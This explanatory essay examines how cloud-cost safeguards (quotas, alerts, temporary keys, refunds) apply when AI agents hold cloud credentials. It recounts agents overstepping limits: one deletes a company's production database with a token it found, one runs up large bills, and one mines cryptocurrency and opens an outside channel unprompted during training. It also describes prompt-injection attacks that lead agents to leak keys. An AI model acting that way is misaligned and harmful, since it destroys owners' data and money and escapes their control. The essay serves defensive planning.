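
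The owner can still ask for a refund, but has to describe the event accurately. Microsoft's credit for resellers requires a compromised account, so an agent's mistake wouldn't qualify. Google's program excludes mining that the customer started. Its terms don't mention agents, but Google would probably treat mining by the customer's agent as mining by the customer.

Providers may voluntarily refund charges from some honest mistakes. A reader commenting on Maruccia's article said he had accidentally left something running that used about $1,000 worth of Gemini, and that Google refunded him after investigating for about a day. This is one unverified comment, but it suggests that admitting a mistake can work at least as well as reporting a theft.

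Long-term commitments can be harder to undo than a few hours of server time. Under Microsoft's 2019 agreement, a customer with an Azure subscription longer than a month can cancel within the first 30 days and pay only for those 30 days. A customer who cancels later has to pay for the rest of the term. If an agent buys a one-year subscription by mistake, an owner who notices in time could save 11 months' charges. A monthly check of all the agent's purchases may miss the deadline by a day or two, so a weekly check is safer.

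A purchase is hardest to classify when a stranger persuades the agent to make it. It looks just like a mistake in the provider's log, but an outsider caused it. AWS's contract still makes the owner responsible for the charges. Evidence of the stranger's instruction could help the owner get a refund, but only the agent's own transcript will contain it.

### Records for a claim

Under its program, Google asks customers for event logs or unusual costs as evidence, and for proof that they were following its best practices. It may also ask for the disk images the attacker used and a copy of the mining software. Customers who have claimed for AI charges compiled similar records. In *~$4,368 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a historically-leaked client-side key*, the customer listed the requests made with each credential, the cost of each product, Google's warning and when they had responded.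 All the charges were for image, video and speech models that the project had never used.

The log, transcripts and disk copy that the owner saved during the clean-up will also support a claim. The owner should add:

- the charges by service and by day, and a few months of normal bills for comparison
- every warning from the provider, with the time it arrived
- the times at which the owner disabled the key and stopped the servers
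- proof of the quotas, alerts, login checks and key permissions that were in place before the theft
- the agent's instructions and its own list of what it ordered

A warning can help or hurt an owner's claim, because it shows both when the unusual use began and when the owner could have acted. In August, AWS (2026) extended its automatic alerts for unusual spending to other companies' models on Bedrock, including Claude, with no setup required. More owners will therefore have a dated warning in their inbox, and they should make sure someone reads it.

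Proof of the earlier settings is the hardest to produce afterwards, because the owner will have changed many of them during the clean-up. It takes a few minutes to save a dated copy of the settings when the agent first gets its key.

The owner should open a support case on the day they discover the theft and add the records later. METR took about three weeks to notice its theft, and an owner who took that long to notice mining on Google Cloud would have about nine days left to file a claim. Disputes can also take a long time to resolve. In *Unauthorized Gemini API usage caused $3,700 bill*, a customer whose dispute had stalled asked Google to confirm in writing that it wouldn't charge them again or send the debt to a collection agency in the meantime. The owner should ask for this in the first message.

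## Which safeguards still work when the key holder is an agent

The defences against cryptojacking assume that whoever misuses the key is a thief. An agent works for the key's owner, so it isn't obvious that the same limits should apply to it. The argument that they should has four premises:

1. A provider carries out the orders of anyone who has a working key.
2. Software can use a key faster than people can react.
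3. Permissions, quotas and time limit the loss.
4. Agents hold keys of this kind.

An owner should therefore limit an agent's key as if it had already leaked, short of disabling it, because the agent needs a working key. Before issuing the key, the owner should imagine a stranger using it, and cut its permissions and quotas until they could accept the result.

### Objections to the argument

A provider can refuse a request even if it comes with a valid credential. NIST, the US standards agency, points to a method called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which it expects to prevent many thefts of tokens (strings that work much like keys). A program must prove with each request that it also holds a second secret, so a thief who has copied only the token can't use it.

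That works against thieves, but the rightful holder passes the same check. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. The agent had found a long-lived token on its user's machine and used it to send a deletion request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains that Railway's system treated the request like any other command from a person or a script. Tying the token to that machine would probably not have prevented the deletion, because the agent was running there.

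Defenders can also use software that responds automatically, such as AWS's quarantine or a script that disables a key when an alarm goes off. But the software can only respond to a sign that something is wrong, and sometimes the damage is done before one appears. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, reports that an agent deleted the company's production data in nine seconds with a single request. A quick automatic response limits the damage from mining, where the cost grows by the hour, but it can't undo a harmful request that has already gone through.

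The premise about limits on the loss is the weakest of the four. Quotas and time limit the bill for servers, but not the harm from deleting a database or sending customer records to a stranger, both of which can happen well within any quota. Only permissions limit that harm. The argument still works with a narrower premise, but permissions then matter much more for an agent's key than they did in the mining cases.

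An owner could also avoid the problem by giving the key to a broker instead of the agent. However, the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, told NIST in March that users commonly give agents their own passwords, keys and login cookies, and called this the most pressing security threat to agents today. The foundation is reporting what its members have seen, without a count, and it promotes the standards that would replace the practice. Brokers can also fail, as the break-ins at LiteLLM gateways showed. According to Cyber Security News (2026), one LiteLLM flaw could let in anyone who sent a one-character token. The broker's credential therefore needs the same limits as a key the agent can read.

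The most practical objection is that locking out an agent, unlike locking out a thief, stops work the owner wants done. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance that CISA also released, recommends using agents only for low-risk tasks and never giving them broad access. Taken strictly, that would rule out much of what people now do with coding agents. The argument from cryptojacking is less restrictive because it concerns only how much power the key carries. But if a job requires permission to delete live data, no setting makes the key harmless, and the owner has to decide whether the job is worth the risk or whether a person should approve each deletion.

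How well the other safeguards work depends on who is causing the trouble and how.

### A stranger copies the key

Stealing cloud keys to run AI models is the same theft as in the mining cases, and most of the safeguards were designed for it. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month. It was charged $14,000 in one day after thieves took long-term keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models on Bedrock.

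The agency had been experimenting with a chatbot based on Haiku, a cheap model, and expected to pay less than $100. But the key gave access to everything on Bedrock, and the expensive models were ready to use because AWS no longer required customers to switch each model on. A policy that allowed only Haiku would have blocked the thieves from using those models. Without the activation step, owners on AWS may also miss an early warning, because a thief no longer has to activate a model before using it.

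### A stranger steers the agent

A stranger can also get the agent to use the key without stealing it. The usual method is prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. An applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the applicant, and the model may comply.

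This works because the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text, from which it predicts what should come next. Nothing in the model reliably separates instructions from material to work on. Developers can make an attack harder by training the model to give the owner's instructions priority, or by marking the outside text as data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by sending the command and the text separately, but he doubts that language models will ever have an equivalent fix.

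He prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that someone tricks into using its powers on their behalf. An agent with a cloud key has whatever powers the key grants. He advises assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools, which is close to treating the key as leaked, although he doesn't mention mining in his argument.

Mitiga's *The Take-Home Test* (2026) describes an attack of this kind on a programmer. Someone posing as a recruiter sent a coding exercise with instructions hidden in files that coding agents read automatically. The programmer asked an agent how to run the project. The agent was set to run commands without approval, and in under two minutes it found a long-term AWS key and sent it to the attacker. The key belonged to an automated build service, so cleaning the programmer's computer would not disable it. Once the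 attacker had the key, the defences against copied keys applied again, as in an ordinary key theft. Mitiga sells cloud security, but its main recommendation, replacing long-term keys with short-lived ones, doesn't require its product.

In January an attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, a coding assistant. Cline's developers used an AI system to read new reports, and anyone on GitHub could file one. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the attacker then exploited several other weaknesses and got a malicious package into an official Cline update.

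Two large tests suggest that such attacks will keep working for now. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks on agents built with 19 different models. A substantial fraction succeeded, the agents rarely refused outright, and more capable models weren't necessarily safer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyses a public competition in which every model was vulnerable to some attacks that did harm and hid it from the user. Some attacks worked for 21 of the 41 harmful actions and on several families of models.

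An attack that rarely works can still succeed against an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working and an attacker can make 1,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that prompt injection may be a permanent problem. Whether an agent should send a piece of information depends on the circumstances. Sending a password reset, for example, is fine if the account's owner asked for it. An attacker can always invent circumstances in which a forbidden request looks proper, and if the developer tightens the rules to stop this, the agent will also refuse proper requests. This seems right about any defence that relies on the agent's judgment, but it doesn't apply to limits enforced outside the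 agent. If a role has no permission to create users, AWS will refuse the request even if an attacker has convinced the agent to make it.

David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the person whose text it is handling. Under this rule, an agent that reads bug reports from the public would have no cloud key while it reads them. It could write a summary, and a separate agent with a key could act once a person had checked the summary. This takes some extra time, but handling a bug report rarely requires starting servers.

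### The agent makes a mistake

In May 2026 somebody gave an agent AWS access and told it to index DN42, a hobby network whose members practise running internet infrastructure. Members estimated that a server costing about $5 a month could have done the job. The agent chose five servers with 48 vCPUs each, plus other services, and deployed the whole set repeatedly. InfoQ reports that the operator noticed about a day later, when their card was charged $6,531.30.

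At the $0.0385 per vCPU-hour used earlier, five such servers cost about $220 a day, so most of the bill must have come from the duplicates and the other services. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) also describes members teasing the agent and trying to waste its traffic, which may have added to the cost. The figures can't be checked independently. As Kelly points out, they come from Lan Tian's account and the operator's own messages.

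The agent's AWS key was due to expire the following week, which the agent mentioned as its deadline. That was too late to prevent the bill, which built up in a day. A low quota would have protected the account, though the operator concluded that they needed a better agent next time. With the default of 5 vCPUs that AWS now lists, the account couldn't have started even one of the 48-vCPU servers.

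InfoQ recommends setting alarms on requests instead of spending before the agent gets its key. AWS logs a request within minutes, long before the cost shows up. If an agent keeps deploying the same servers, a request alarm can catch it after a few duplicates instead of a day's worth. Such an alarm wouldn't have saved the PocketOS database, which the agent deleted with a single request. The agent had been working on an unrelated problem and, according to Abdelwahab, treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing it.

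### The agent does something nobody asked for

An agent has also mined cryptocurrency without anyone stealing a key. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by researchers affiliated with Alibaba, describes how they trained an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts tasks by running commands, a program scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged attempts from the training servers to reach internal systems, along with traffic that looked like mining.

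The researchers first suspected an intruder or a wrong network setting. But the alerts returned at irregular intervals over several training runs, so the researchers compared the alert times with their own records. The alerts coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the records showed that it had started the commands responsible for the traffic. It had mined cryptocurrency on graphics processors assigned to the training and opened a channel to an outside computer. No prompt included instructions to do either, and the tasks didn't require it.

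It is unknown why the agent mined cryptocurrency. The researchers call the behaviour "instrumental side effects" of using tools under reinforcement learning. "Instrumental" usually describes a step towards some goal, but they don't name a goal that mining served or show that it raised the agent's score. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* presents the mining as a way to get a high score or reward, although it also says that the trigger is unclear. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* calls it a "side hustle". The paper supports neither description. The behaviour occurred on the training servers, but Live Science wrongly reports that it didn't appear during training. The researchers meant only that the firewall had noticed it first.

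The paper's account of the incident leaves out how much the agent mined, for how long and into whose wallet. It also doesn't discuss whether something the agent read or installed could have led it to mine. So the incident is good evidence that an agent can start mining without being told to, but we can learn little from it about how often this happens or what causes it.

The safeguards for keys played no role, because no key had leaked and the agent didn't need to order servers. It used machines the researchers had already given it. A network firewall detected its traffic. ROME's training system can restrict each agent's network access, but the researchers don't explain why that didn't stop the traffic.

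Unrequested behaviour can also look purposeful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reviewed incidents from that summer in which agents took unauthorised actions against real systems. It found that the agents seemed fixed on completing their task, or appearing to complete it, rather than on any larger aim. An agent can also take the thief's role. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had used stolen credentials to break into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

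### The safeguards compared

In the table, I marks an entry that rests on an incident or a live test, and R one that rests on reasoning.

| Safeguard | Stranger copies the key | Stranger steers the agent | Agent makes a mistake | Agent does something nobody asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret scanning | Works where scanners look (I) | Misses a key that the agent sends straight to the attacker (I) | Nothing to find, because no key leaked (I) | Nothing to find, because no key leaked (I) |
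| Quarantine | Blocks mining within minutes, if a scanner finds the key (I) | Doesn't start unless the key appears in public (R) | Doesn't start (R) | Doesn't start (R) |
| Quotas | Limit how many servers the thief can run (I) | Limit servers in the same way (R) | Limit new servers (R), but not deletion (I) | Don't restrict machines the agent already has (I) |
| Anomaly alerts | Often work, because the thief connects from elsewhere (I) | Weaker, because the commands look like normal work (I) | Useful for new servers (R), too late for a single deletion (I) | Caught mining through network traffic (I) |
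| Temporary credentials | Make the copy useless after a while (R) | Limit use of a stolen copy, but not what the agent does meanwhile (R) | Little help if the mistake comes before expiry (I) | No help if the agent needs no key (I) |
| Refunds | Common for small bills, uncertain for large ones (I) | Uncertain, because the log shows the owner's own agent (R) | Possible, at least in part (I) | Unlikely for mining by the owner's own agent (R) |

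Scanning and quarantine, the two fastest defences in the mining cases, do almost nothing in the other three columns. The R entries for quarantine are still fairly reliable, since AWS applies it only to keys it believes are exposed. Temporary credentials get an R because their benefit is inferred from how expiry works, not from a known case of expiry stopping a theft.

The entry on refunds for mistakes rests mainly on DN42, where AWS reportedly cut the bill by 71%, to $1,894. One negotiated discount is too little evidence to budget for a similar reduction. The entry on alerts for when a stranger steers the agent comes from Mitiga's case, in which security software on the programmer's computer raised no alarm. An alarm in the cloud account might have worked better once the thief began using the key from another network. The joint guidance similarly warns that when a trusted agent carries out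 a stranger's request, the logs look legitimate and the owner takes longer to notice.

Permissions apply in the same way whether the agent is obeying its owner, a stranger or neither, so they don't need their own row. But as ROME showed, cloud permissions don't control what a program does on a machine it can already use, so the owner also has to limit which outside addresses that machine can reach.

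### Where the comparison with mining breaks down

A miner wants only computing time, so the early thefts were fairly easy to recover from. The owner deleted the servers, asked for a refund and still had all their data. An agent's key may also allow someone to delete or disclose the data, which a refund doesn't undo. The largest-bill calculation leaves out this kind of loss, so an agent's owner should also list what the key could be used to destroy or reveal.

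The best safeguard against deletion is a delay before it becomes permanent. Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but requests from programs took effect at once. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the same delay for programs. It also recovered PocketOS's data, which had seemed lost because the request had also hidden the backups. An owner whose provider has no such delay can keep a backup under a credential that the agent can't reach. Disclosure has no similar remedy, and once a stranger has read the customer records, the only limit that would have helped is a key without permission to read them.

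The other difference is that an owner can tell an agent what the budget is and why it matters, while a thief would ignore any such request. In *INFUSE*, strengthening the agents' instructions was the most effective single defence against prompt injection, although its effect on their ordinary work varied between models. The DN42 agent at first refused to write code in the network's registry because its instructions required permission, but nobody seems to have given it a comparable rule about money.

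But instructions can fail without warning. After the PocketOS agent deleted the database, Crane asked it to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it does show that having rules wasn't enough. Instructions make harm less likely, but they don't reduce the worst damage the agent could do, and they have no effect on a stranger with a copy of the key.

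Giving the agent both the rule and the limit therefore helps. If the owner caps the account at 10 vCPUs and tells the agent about the cap, the agent can plan a smaller test instead of discovering the limit through failed requests. The owner can also tell the agent to stop and ask if a credential is missing or refused. The PocketOS agent used a token it found on the machine, and Railway says that token gave access to the user's entire account. Removing such tokens before the agent starts work is safer than trusting it not to use them.
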